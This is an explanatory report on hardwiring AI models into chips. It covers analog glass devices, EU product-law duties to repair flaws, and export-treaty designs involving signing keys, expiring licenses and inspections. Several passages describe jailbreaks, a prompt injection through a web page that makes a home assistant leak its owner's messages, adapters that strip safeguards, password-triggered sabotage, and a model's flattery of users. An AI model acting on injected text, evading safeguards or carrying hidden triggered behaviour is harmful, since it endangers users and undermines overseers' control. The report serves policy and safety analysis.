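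A low return rate would matter more for a dangerous model than for the flawed Pentium, because people who kept the Pentium mainly risked mistakes in their own work. If a hardwired model could help people make weapons, those who wanted that help would be the least likely to return the chip. Even where the law requires a seller to recall a product, the owner can keep it. A data center operator, by contrast, owns all the chips and can replace every one.

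### When the material does the computing

Liu and colleagues' chips are digital, like the HC1, so a replacement with the same weights will behave the same way. Wright and colleagues propose to go further and use the physics of a material to carry out most or all of a model's computation. They call such a device a physical foundation model, after the usual term for a large general-purpose AI model.

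The main example is a long rod of glass. A pulse of laser light carries the input as a pattern across the beam. The refractive index, which determines how much the glass slows and bends light, varies from point to point inside the rod, and these variations act as the weights. They reshape the pattern as the light passes through, and detectors at the far end turn the result back into numbers.

Each weight would take up a cube about one micrometer wide, so a trillion of them would fit in a rod one millimeter thick and a meter long. Wright and colleagues roughly calculate that one pass through the model would use about 100 microjoules, a ten-thousandth of what they assume for GPUs. Nobody has built such a device, and the researchers warn that their estimates for the electronics around the glass may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

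They list the reduced scope for malicious modification as a security benefit of fixing a model in hardware this way, but they expect errors to be hard to correct efficiently without physically changing the device. As applied physicists, they say they are far from experts in AI safety, and their short answer to the safety questions they raise is that they do not know.

An analog device might protect its weights from theft better than a digital chip does. Wright and colleagues consider reverse engineering practically impossible at such a small scale. But if the weights can't be read out, nobody can check that a finished device contains the right ones.

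### Why each copy needs its own test

A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Small manufacturing differences rarely push a signal from one range into the other, so working chips with the same weights do the same calculations. A developer can test the model thoroughly on one chip, and the factory only has to check that the others calculate correctly.

In an analog device, the material's exact properties are the weights. If the refractive index at one point is slightly off, that copy has a slightly different weight, and no circuit rounds it back to the intended value. Each copy has its own small errors, which can add up as light moves through the rod. Two devices from the same factory are therefore slightly different models, and a safety test on one doesn't show that the other is safe.

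Testing a sample gives only limited reassurance. If a company tests 300 devices out of a million and all of them pass, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the million are faulty, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 faulty devices.

The devices would also change with age. Wright and colleagues expect cosmic radiation and repeated heating and cooling to damage them, so a model that passed its factory test might fail later. They suggest regular inspections like those for cars, but note that nobody yet knows which failures to look for or what the warning signs would be. At their estimate of 100 nanoseconds per pass, a device could process a million test inputs in a tenth of a second, so speed would not be an obstacle.

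They think this variation would interfere with safety training and unlearning. It could disturb a safeguard that depends on precise weight values, so some copies might refuse a dangerous request that others would answer. Because the variation is random, it would not pull the weights back toward their old values, as rounding can after unlearning.

Variation between devices could also hinder attackers, because an adapter or prompt carefully tuned on one device might work less well on another. It would not stop attacks that exploit a tendency all copies share, such as answering a request when it is spread over several messages.

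### Repairing part of the device

Wright and colleagues suggest building the hardware from separate modules, so that technicians can find and replace a faulty one. This would keep much of the protection against tampering, because an attacker would need to manufacture a module instead of writing a file. Replacing modules would work well for physical damage, such as a crack in the glass, but less well for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which had no single location in the weights. To correct such a fault, the maker might have to replace most of the modules, which would be little better than replacing the whole device.

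They also suggest leaving a small share of the parameters reprogrammable, for example by using memristors, electronic components whose resistance a circuit can change. Tuning these parameters might need only forward passes through the hardware, so correcting each copy's manufacturing errors would take little computation. But as with the HC1's adapter memory, an owner who could write to these parameters could also remove safeguards.

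Their third remedy is to put small digital neural networks before and after the fixed part and train them to compensate for its errors. The developer can train these networks just once if all copies behave alike, but each copy may need its own if they differ. The networks can change only what enters and leaves the fixed part, so they give both the developer and an attacker less control than adapters in every layer would. They might still be enough for an attacker, because the trained prefixes that Malladi and colleagues tested also work by adding something in front of the conversation.

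A signature check could limit who changes the reprogrammable parameters or the outer networks. But if every device needs its own corrections, the developer can't sign one file for all of them. It would have to measure each device, train a correction for it and sign the result, then repeat this as the device aged. If the developer let devices tune themselves instead, the signature check would no longer limit what they load.

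If none of these repairs works, the owner needs a new device. Wright and colleagues expect models to reach the market as new hardware about once a year, and they worry about the waste from discarded devices, although simple materials such as glass could be melted down. Because analog parts degrade, the devices may be safe to use for a shorter time than digital ones. This would limit how long a flawed model stayed in service only if worn-out devices stopped working, and one that kept running might be more dangerous than a new one.

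### Oversight by hardware generation

Wright and colleagues argue that it might be easier to regulate how such systems develop. A model in fixed hardware can learn very little during its lifetime, and thousands of copies can't pool what they learn the way copies of a model in a data center can. Major changes would come with each new generation of hardware, after people had a chance to examine them.

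They also describe how devices could record surprises and lessons from their use so that the next generation could benefit. People would choose which records to include before training the next model, then test the trained model before putting it into hardware.

Replacing the chip has advantages over frequent software updates like those to GPT-4o. A company that changes a hardwired model has to order parts from a factory and pay for them, which is hard to do by accident or overnight. On Liu and colleagues' chips, every change takes 160 new masks. Outside testers could examine the new weights on GPUs while the factory prepared the masks, but if they found a fault, the company would lose the money it had already spent.

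Less frequent updates can also mean larger ones. A developer who updates a model five times a year can look for the cause of a new problem among a few recent changes. A yearly generation would give testers more time, but it would also combine many more changes for them to test. That creates more chances for harmful combinations like the one OpenAI blames for GPT-4o's flattery.

An operator can still change the model's tools and prompt between generations. The record of lessons could become another way around the restriction, because a device that can read its own record while answering questions can change its behavior from experience before the next generation. To preserve the benefit for oversight, the designer would have to let people read the record but keep it out of the model's input.

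Wright and colleagues also hope that tying a model to a physical material will help people understand it, much as studying steam engines led to thermodynamics, which sets limits on what any engine can do. A regulator could use such limits to work out how fast a device can compute or how much energy it must use. They would be less useful for predicting what the model will say. Engineers already understand the transistors in a GPU very well, but that knowledge has not explained why a model flatters its users.

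The biggest gap in the argument is that training happens on other hardware. Wright and colleagues expect developers to design at least the first of these devices with simulations on ordinary digital computers, where weights remain writable. Between two hardware generations, a company could train and use dozens of new models on its own GPUs. A regulator could control what reaches the fixed devices by reviewing each generation, but would need separate access to the company's data centers to oversee models that the company never builds into such devices.

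## European law that requires products to be updatable

A company may find it hard to sell a model in Europe that it can't repair. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security flaws for years after the sale, normally by sending out updates. The Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including chips sold separately as components. A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

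The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a consumer device with a hardwired model, and to cards that a company buys for its own servers. It generally doesn't apply to a chatbot in the developer's data center, because the user receives no product. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the Act does cover an online service that the manufacturer's own product needs to work. Medical devices are outside the Act because they have separate regulations.

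### What manufacturers must do, and from when

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. When a manufacturer first supplies a product, the product must have no known vulnerability that an attacker could use in practice. Where applicable, products must also "ensure that vulnerabilities can be addressed through security updates".

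After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years. The period can be shorter only if people are likely to use the product for less time, and should be longer for products that last longer, as microprocessors often do. Li recommends hardwiring for models that need an update every year or two, so a manufacturer might argue for a shorter period because customers will replace the chip when an update is due. But the period must reflect what users can reasonably expect, and many would expect support for as long as the device works.

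Each unit has its own support period. In the Commission's example, a company that sells 10,000 devices in 2028 and 5,000 identical ones in 2030 must set a new period for the second batch. A company that sold the same hardwired chip from 2028 to 2032 would therefore have to handle the model's vulnerabilities until 2037.

A manufacturer must also report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. It has 24 hours to alert a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to give them more detail. Once a fix or workaround exists, it has two weeks to send them its last report. It must also tell the affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker getting malicious code into the channel for security updates. Using a stolen key to send out adapters would probably count as such an incident.

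The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, even to products already on the market. The manufacturer's other duties start on December 11, 2027, and products that reached the market earlier are exempt unless substantially modified. A chip sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the Act requiring its maker to repair it. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act changed none of these dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

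### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The Act doesn't mention jailbreaks, so whether it covers them depends on how its definitions apply. An earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems, their users or other people.

Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and a home assistant with a hardwired model reads the page and sends the stranger its owner's messages. This fits the definition well, because an outsider has used a flaw in the product to harm its user. One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that help people interpret a law but aren't binding) supports this reading by listing "adversarial attacks" among the vulnerabilities specific to AI. The recital concerns only high-risk AI systems, but the same weakness would presumably be a vulnerability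 in an ordinary device too.

An owner who jailbreaks their own device to get instructions for a weapon is a harder case, but the text is clear that the manufacturer has no duty to report it. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor uses it without the permission of the system's owner, and here the owner is using it. If an outsider used the same jailbreak against a company's customer-service device, the manufacturer might have to report it.

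The law can be read either way on whether an owner's jailbreak reveals a vulnerability. The broad definition of a cyber threat includes harm to other people, which suggests that it does. But the recital on AI refers to "unauthorised third parties", and the European Commission treats people who hack their own devices for fun as misusing them. Manufacturers have to warn users about significant security risks from foreseeable misuse, but the Act seems designed to protect owners from attackers and probably does little to protect other people from harm an owner causes.

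A harmful answer that nobody provoked is probably not a vulnerability, since no attacker is involved. On this reading, GPT-4o's flattery would fall outside the definition, as would bad medical advice in reply to an honest question. The Act leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other laws, including the EU's general product safety rules.

### Selling a model that nobody can update

A sealed chip may still be legal to sell, because the requirement for security updates applies only "where applicable". A manufacturer that considers a requirement inapplicable must justify this in the product's technical documentation. According to another recital, one possible reason is that the requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product. The manufacturer should then address any risk in another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users.

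Whether fixed weights are part of a product's nature in this sense is open to interpretation. A manufacturer could point out that a chip with no write path can't accept new weights. However, the recital's example is a product that must follow an outdated technical standard to work with other equipment, whereas hardwiring a model is the manufacturer's own choice. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, companies can't use cost or commercial strategy to decide how much risk is acceptable, and may have to change a product's design if other measures are not enough. A regulator could therefore conclude that the chip needs adapter memory.

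The manufacturer of a complete device may not need the exception, because the requirement applies to the whole product and the manufacturer can update the operating system, system prompt and filter even if the weights are fixed. The maker of a bare sealed chip has much less to update. A company that builds the chip into its own device is responsible for vulnerabilities in the whole device, including the chip.

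The rule against known vulnerabilities could stop a manufacturer's sales before anyone considers a recall. If a serious jailbreak counts as an exploitable vulnerability and no filter can block it, every new unit leaves the factory with a known flaw. The manufacturer would have to stop supplying the device in the EU until it had chips with better weights. Shops could still sell the units they already had, because the European Commission applies this rule when the manufacturer first supplies each unit.

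### A filter, a signed adapter or a new chip

Even if a manufacturer can justify selling a product without updatable weights, the law still requires it to "address and remediate" vulnerabilities found later, without delay and in proportion to the risk. The remedy doesn't have to change the flawed part. The European Commission accepts a range of remedies, including workarounds and instructions for disabling a feature, so a filter update that blocks a jailbreak could satisfy the duty. How reliable the filter must be is open to interpretation. One that misses 1 percent of attacks might be good enough for a device that only answers questions, but not for an assistant that can unlock the front door.

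A signed adapter comes closer to an ordinary security update, and the law's text does not exclude it. The manufacturer would normally have to provide it free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from changes to the product's functions. Separation may not be feasible on a chip with room for only one adapter, in which case the Commission allows a combined update.

The Act also favors signed adapters over open ones. Products must protect their programs and settings from changes "not authorised by the user", and an open-adapter chip would meet this requirement only if the host kept intruders out. But the requirement protects the user, while the signature checks described earlier were also meant to restrict the user. The Act gives users the right to turn off automatic updates, and the Commission does not hold the manufacturer responsible if a user doesn't install an update. A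 chip that refused to run without the latest adapter would go further than the Act requires and might conflict with that right.

Manufacturers must also keep each security update available for at least ten years. Old adapters with known gaps would therefore stay easy to find, which is another reason for a chip to reject outdated versions.

The text doesn't mention replacement units as a form of security update, but it requires a manufacturer whose product breaks the rules to take whatever corrective measures are necessary. The Commission also suggests replacing a faulty component when its supplier won't help. A free replacement chip would therefore probably satisfy the duty if it arrived soon enough. The two months that Taalas needs to make new chips, plus delivery and fitting, are hard to reconcile with "without delay", so the manufacturer would probably need a filter or a warning in the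 meantime.

A replacement chip with corrected weights would also not qualify for the Act's spare-parts exemption, which covers only parts identical to the originals. As Orrick explains, a non-identical part is a product in its own right, so the manufacturer would have to show that the new chip complies with the Act too.

If no remedy is adequate, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the product from sale or recall it. The Commission expects this to be rare and most likely to involve hardware.

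### Corrective action under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers some faults that the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust as well as secure, so if a hardwired model for ranking job applicants made serious errors, its provider could have to act even if nobody had tampered with it.

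Most chat devices are not high-risk. The category mainly covers AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. The duty was due to apply to AI for sensitive uses from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed this to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

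Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Developers often revise ordinary models, and a large enough revision would end the exemption. A sealed chip's weights never change, so its model could stay exempt for as long as the chip works.

A provider can immediately switch off a faulty chip in its own data center. After it sells a chip, what it can do about a fault depends on the chip's design.

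| Action | Sealed chip already sold | Signed-adapter chip already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | New prompt or filter, if the owner installs it; new weights only in a new chip | New adapter as well, if the owner installs it |
| Withdraw | Stops further sales but doesn't affect chips that customers have | Same |
| Disable | Possible only if the device has a remote switch or depends on an online service | Also possible if the chip needs regular approval from the provider to keep running |
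| Recall | Possible, but owners have to send the chip back or stop using it | Same |

A company that uses a chip to rank job applicants would probably cooperate, because it has its own legal duties and a reputation to protect. The provider of a sealed chip could then fulfil the duty by telling its customers to switch the chip off. Only disabling the chip would stop an owner who wanted to keep using a dangerous model, and the manufacturer would have to build in that ability before the sale.

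### Official guidance so far

The January 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ has no entry on AI models. The closest entry is about recalling hardware with a flaw that the manufacturer can't fix. Orrick's summary of the July guidance doesn't discuss fixed weights either, though it reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap. A document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on this overlap among those planned.

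Neither the FAQ nor the guidance is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of either Act. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a sealed chip in 2028 would have to make its own argument in the technical documentation that the chip complies, and a regulator could reject that argument after the chips were in people's homes.

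## Exporting hardwired chips under an international agreement

Two governments could also settle by treaty who may change, repair or switch off a hardwired model. An addendum to *AI baked into silicon* suggests why they might want such a deal, using the example of a country that buys one million chips with a language model adapted to its own society, culture and language. The buyer can then run public services without depending on a foreign supplier. The seller doesn't hand over general computing power, because the chips can't run other models, such as ones built for military purposes.

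The seller may be giving away more than this suggests, because an army could use a general-purpose language model to write software or plan deliveries. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that controls on a chip can't reliably prevent such uses, because the chip can't observe what people do with its answers.

### A hypothetical agreement

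Suppose a supplier state provides a million hardwired chips to a partner, which promises not to train advanced models. The model is secret, because fixed weights would add little protection if the partner could download it. Each copy has a trillion weights and runs on 50 chips, as Taalas expects for its HC2, so the partner receives 20,000 working copies. In the sixth month, testers discover that a series of harmless-looking questions gets the model to give expert help with making a biological weapon.

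Such a late discovery is realistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that users often keep finding new capabilities for months after a model's release. Tests before export therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The supplier wants to be sure that the partner can't retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and it wants a way to repair faults. The partner wants reliable service, and it doesn't want the supplier to be able to switch off the chips from abroad or secretly change the model. These aims conflict because any channel that lets the supplier send a repair could also carry a hidden change, and any mechanism that can stop a dangerous model could also stop a useful one during a political dispute.

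Harack and colleagues describe an earlier case of this problem. The United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the United States block their use. No method available at the time could determine whether it could.

Hardwired chips make the partner's promise easier to check in one respect. They can't train a new large model, so inspectors don't need to monitor what the million chips compute, as they would with GPUs. Inspectors would still have to look for other processors. The partner could also train a model on those processors using the chips' answers, which Harack and colleagues expect to be very hard to detect.

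### What fixed weights guarantee to each side

The base weights don't change after delivery. Without having to trust each other's software, the supplier knows that the partner hasn't trained away the safeguards in the weights, and the partner knows that the supplier hasn't altered the weights.

Researchers have proposed ways to get a similar guarantee from programmable chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that an international authority approve a specific task, such as running a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a certain Nvidia server, and issue the code for it. The chips would run nothing else. Harack and colleagues sketch a device that encrypts its model with a key derived from the chip's physical enclosure, then burns fuses so that nobody can install another model. They call the idea speculative and don't know whether the enclosure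 would survive ordinary wear.

A hardwired chip ties the hardware to one model without needing such a lock. However, it has no list of approved programs from which an authority could remove the dangerous model in month six. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* treats it as essential that governments can change the rules without changing the hardware. Aarne and Petrie develop the same approach, using a security processor to enforce updatable rules on a programmable AI chip. Their ideas about signatures, licenses and inspection are still useful for hardwired chips. But Aarne and Petrie don't discuss models built into circuitry, and they give no evidence that governments would accept a model nobody can change.

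Fixed weights are also no proof to the partner that the model was sound when it arrived. Harack and colleagues describe models that reveal a dangerous ability only after someone enters a password, and they warn that known tests might not find it. A supplier could sabotage a model in the same way, for example by making a ministry's assistant leak documents when an email contains a secret phrase. The partner couldn't train this behavior away, because the weights on a sealed chip can't be changed.

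The circuits could also contain a hidden off-switch. Aarne and Petrie propose checking programmable chips for secret alterations by testing a random sample of about one in a thousand and examining some of the sampled chips under a microscope. If someone had altered 1,000 of the million chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

On a hardwired chip, the same images could reveal the secret weights to the partner. One solution is a jointly run facility, which Harack and colleagues suggest for other sensitive hardware. Engineers from both countries would examine the chips there together and take no images home. Liu and colleagues designed a chip that stores its weights in the upper wires. With a chip like that, the supplier could strip those wires from a sample before the partner studied the circuits below, but the partner would then have to accept the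 upper wires without inspecting them. Even with a complete set of weights, the partner couldn't rule out a hidden behavior, because nobody can reliably find one by reading the weights.

The supplier also has a better chance than the partner of finding flaws later. It can study the weights on GPUs and fine-tune them to bring out hidden abilities, while the partner can only query the chips. The supplier would therefore probably discover the month-six problem first, and could warn the partner, say nothing or exploit the flaw. The agreement could require both sides to report serious flaws. However, Harack and colleagues note that states have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies despite the World Health Organization's rules.

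### Four arrangements in month six

With sealed chips, the supplier can send the partner a new filter that reads whole conversations and blocks the dangerous series of questions. A cooperative government would probably install it, but a laboratory or ministry that controlled one set of 50 chips could run them without the filter, and the supplier couldn't prevent that. Better weights require new chips. Once the new model had been trained and tested, making the chips would take at least two months, if production were as fast as Taalas says. Until they arrived, the partner would have to choose between running the flawed model and closing the services that depended on it.

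With signed-adapter chips, the supplier can train a repair and send it as a file. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that updates can travel by any channel, so the partner could keep its chips offline and carry the file in by hand. The partner could first test the repair on a few sets to see whether hospitals and schools still got good answers. However, someone who wants the dangerous answers will keep the old adapter unless the chip forces a change.

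With open-adapter chips, the partner can make repairs and adapt the model to new laws or a minority language without asking anyone. It can also remove the safeguards, even without the secret weights, because methods that use only forward passes can train an adapter on the chips. In month six, someone with a set of chips could go beyond the known questions and train an adapter to bring out the dangerous ability more fully. This arrangement suits a supplier only if it trusts the partner or the model is too weak to do serious harm.

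Under the fourth arrangement, the supplier keeps the hardware and the partner uses the model over a network. The supplier can block the questions the same day and replace the weights soon after. It can also read the partner's requests, change the model or end the service. Harack and colleagues warn that a country might consider it dangerous to build important services on such access without serious political commitments from the supplier. For example, US export controls interrupted users' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while a country with its own hardwired chips would have kept its service.

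| Arrangement | Tampering | Repair in month six | Partner's autonomy | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chips | Nobody can retrain the model, but the partner controls prompts and filters | A filter, if the partner installs it; otherwise new chips | High, provided that the chips have no hidden off-switch | Circuits before delivery, then the number and location of chips |
| Signed-adapter chips | Difficult while the key is safe and the check works | An adapter, if the partner loads it | Depends on who holds the key | As for sealed chips, plus the signature check and each adapter |
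| Open-adapter chips | Easy for whoever controls the host | Either side can make an adapter, but the host's owner can remove it | Highest | Would have to cover every adapter in use |
| Network access | The partner can't reach the weights | The supplier can act at once | Low | The partner needs evidence from the supplier's data center |

For the network arrangement, Harack and colleagues suggest that the supplier's hardware produce verifiable evidence that the agreed model is running and that nobody is copying the partner's data. This evidence could expose a hidden change, but it couldn't stop the supplier from ending the service.

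The two countries could combine arrangements, running essential services such as hospitals on sealed chips with a weaker model and giving researchers access to a stronger one over the network. A dangerous ability would then be more likely to appear in the stronger model, which the supplier could correct, and hospitals could stay open if the connection were lost.

### Who holds the signing key

If the supplier alone holds the signing key for signed-adapter chips, it can issue the month-six repair as soon as it finishes testing. The partner can check that the dangerous questions no longer work, but not whether the adapter does anything else. The supplier could also refuse to sign adapters that the partner wants for its own purposes.

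Even an honest supplier would have trouble proving that it had not secretly signed an update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that a signature proves someone approved an update, but proving that nobody approved one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. A spy inside the partner's data center might load an adapter that the partner's government had never seen. To guard against this, the chip could report a fingerprint of the adapter it was running, which the partner could compare with that of the approved adapter.

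If the partner alone held the key, the chips would still be protected against intruders, but the partner could sign an adapter that removed the safeguards. For the supplier, this would be little different from an open-adapter design.

The chip could instead require signatures from both countries. The supplier then couldn't make changes without the partner's approval, and the partner couldn't remove safeguards alone. But each country would have a veto. In month six, the partner might demand more chips in return for its signature, or refuse to sign because it considers the danger exaggerated. Aarne and Petrie observe that when every party must approve a new restriction, the one most willing to accept risk effectively decides. Joint control also fails if either country loses its key or someone destroys it.

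A third key, held by an international body, would help with both problems if the chip accepted any two of the three signatures. The supplier and the body could approve the repair over the partner's objection. The partner and the body could approve a repair if the supplier refused, although somebody would have to train it without the secret weights. Neither country could change the model alone, and losing one key wouldn't block repairs. The partner would have to trust the body not to side with the supplier, because those two together could approve any change.

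The body would need a way to test adapters before signing them. The supplier could give it a set of 50 hardwired chips, on which it could test each adapter without seeing the weights. The partner would use the same hardware, so the test results should apply directly to the partner's chips. With an ordinary secret model, the supplier would have to share the weights or give the body remote access.

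An international body might still take weeks to reach a decision. The agreement could let the supplier sign an emergency repair that lapsed after 30 days unless another key holder confirmed it. It would have to limit how often the supplier could do this, or the supplier could keep issuing new ones. Harack and colleagues see a similar difficulty with any international power to shut down dangerous AI. An adversary could use that power to gain an advantage in war or trade, but if small groups of states can veto it, it may almost never be used.

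Whoever holds the key, the partner can still leave an approved repair unloaded, unless the chip stops working without it after a certain date.

### Expiry and the partner's objections

A supplier that can't repair a model may settle for being able to end its use. Even a sealed chip could require a license to keep running, since checking a license doesn't change the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a license as a signed file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator gets another license. Intel already sells licenses that unlock certain functions of its processors.

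*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so they can block an order to stop, but they can't produce a new license without the private key.

How well expiry works in month six depends on how the license measures use. If each license lasts three calendar months, the second expires at the end of month six, and the supplier can refuse to issue a third. If each lasts one year, the partner can run the flawed model for another six months.

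A computation limit does not require a tamper-proof clock, but a lightly used set of chips could take years to reach it, and a person seeking help with a weapon might need only a few hours of use in total. Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it has the same weakness, because the chip would still give dangerous answers, only more slowly.

The partner's main objection is that expiry amounts to delayed remote shutdown. The supplier could withhold licenses over a trade dispute, and the partner might suspect that a reported danger was an excuse. One answer is for the chip to accept a license from any of several states. In a similar plan for programmable chips, Aarne and Petrie point out that all of these states would have to agree before anyone could disable a device. The partner would be much safer from political pressure, but in month six a single friendly government could keep the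 dangerous model running. If the partner could issue licenses itself, nobody else could stop the chips. O'Gara and colleagues list joint licensing systems among the problems that still need research.

The countries could instead guarantee a minimum service. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that return to a small set of permanently allowed uses when their license expires, such as running a model that the authorities have declared safe. It warns that permanent approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. A sealed chip can return only to its one model, which in this scenario is the flawed one. The supplier could reduce the harm from a shutdown by providing a separate stock of chips that run a weaker model and need no license.

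Expiry would probably be most valuable in the first year, before open-weight models caught up with the exported one. After that, the supplier would have little safety reason to keep the power to shut down the chips. The agreement could therefore replace short licenses with a permanent one after a year or two, unless an independent review found the model was still unusually dangerous.

### Leases and returns

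Under a lease, the supplier keeps ownership of the chips and the partner returns them on a fixed date or when a serious flaw is discovered. *AI baked into silicon* predicts that such chips would become outdated quickly if AI keeps improving, though they would still be useful for administration and health care. Regular exchanges would therefore give the partner better models as well as fixes for flaws. The supplier could hold a large deposit and refund it as the partner returned the chips.

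The partner would object that a lease makes it dependent on the next delivery. Once public services relied on the chips, the supplier could raise the price or attach political conditions. The partner could insist on receiving and testing the replacements before it returned anything, but in month six this would mean using the flawed model for at least two more months. The supplier has reason to worry too, because the partner could keep the chips if relations broke down, even though the supplier legally owns them.

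Even a partner that returned almost all the chips might keep a complete set, which is only 50 chips out of a million. If each chip used about 200 watts, like the HC1's card, the set would need about ten kilowatts and could run in an ordinary building. An inspector who checked 1,000 chips at random would have about a 5 percent chance of detecting at least one of the 50 missing chips. The inspector would have to check about 58,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

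The partner could also report working chips as broken. If 1 percent failed in a year, that would be 10,000 chips, the number in 200 complete sets. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody can use false reports to hide a diversion.

To help inspectors count the chips, each one could use its own private key to sign replies to servers in known locations. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the time a reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. Inspectors could check all million chips this way without visiting each one, but the partner would have to connect them to a network and reveal roughly where they were, which its military might refuse to do. A chip that failed to reply might be stolen, broken or switched off. If the chips also needed licenses, the supplier could stop issuing them for any chip that the partner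 couldn't account for.

If the chips were replaced, the partner would also have to inspect the new ones and test the model for hidden behavior again, because the weights would be different. If the old model had run for six months with only one known flaw, and a filter could block that flaw, the partner might reasonably prefer to keep it.
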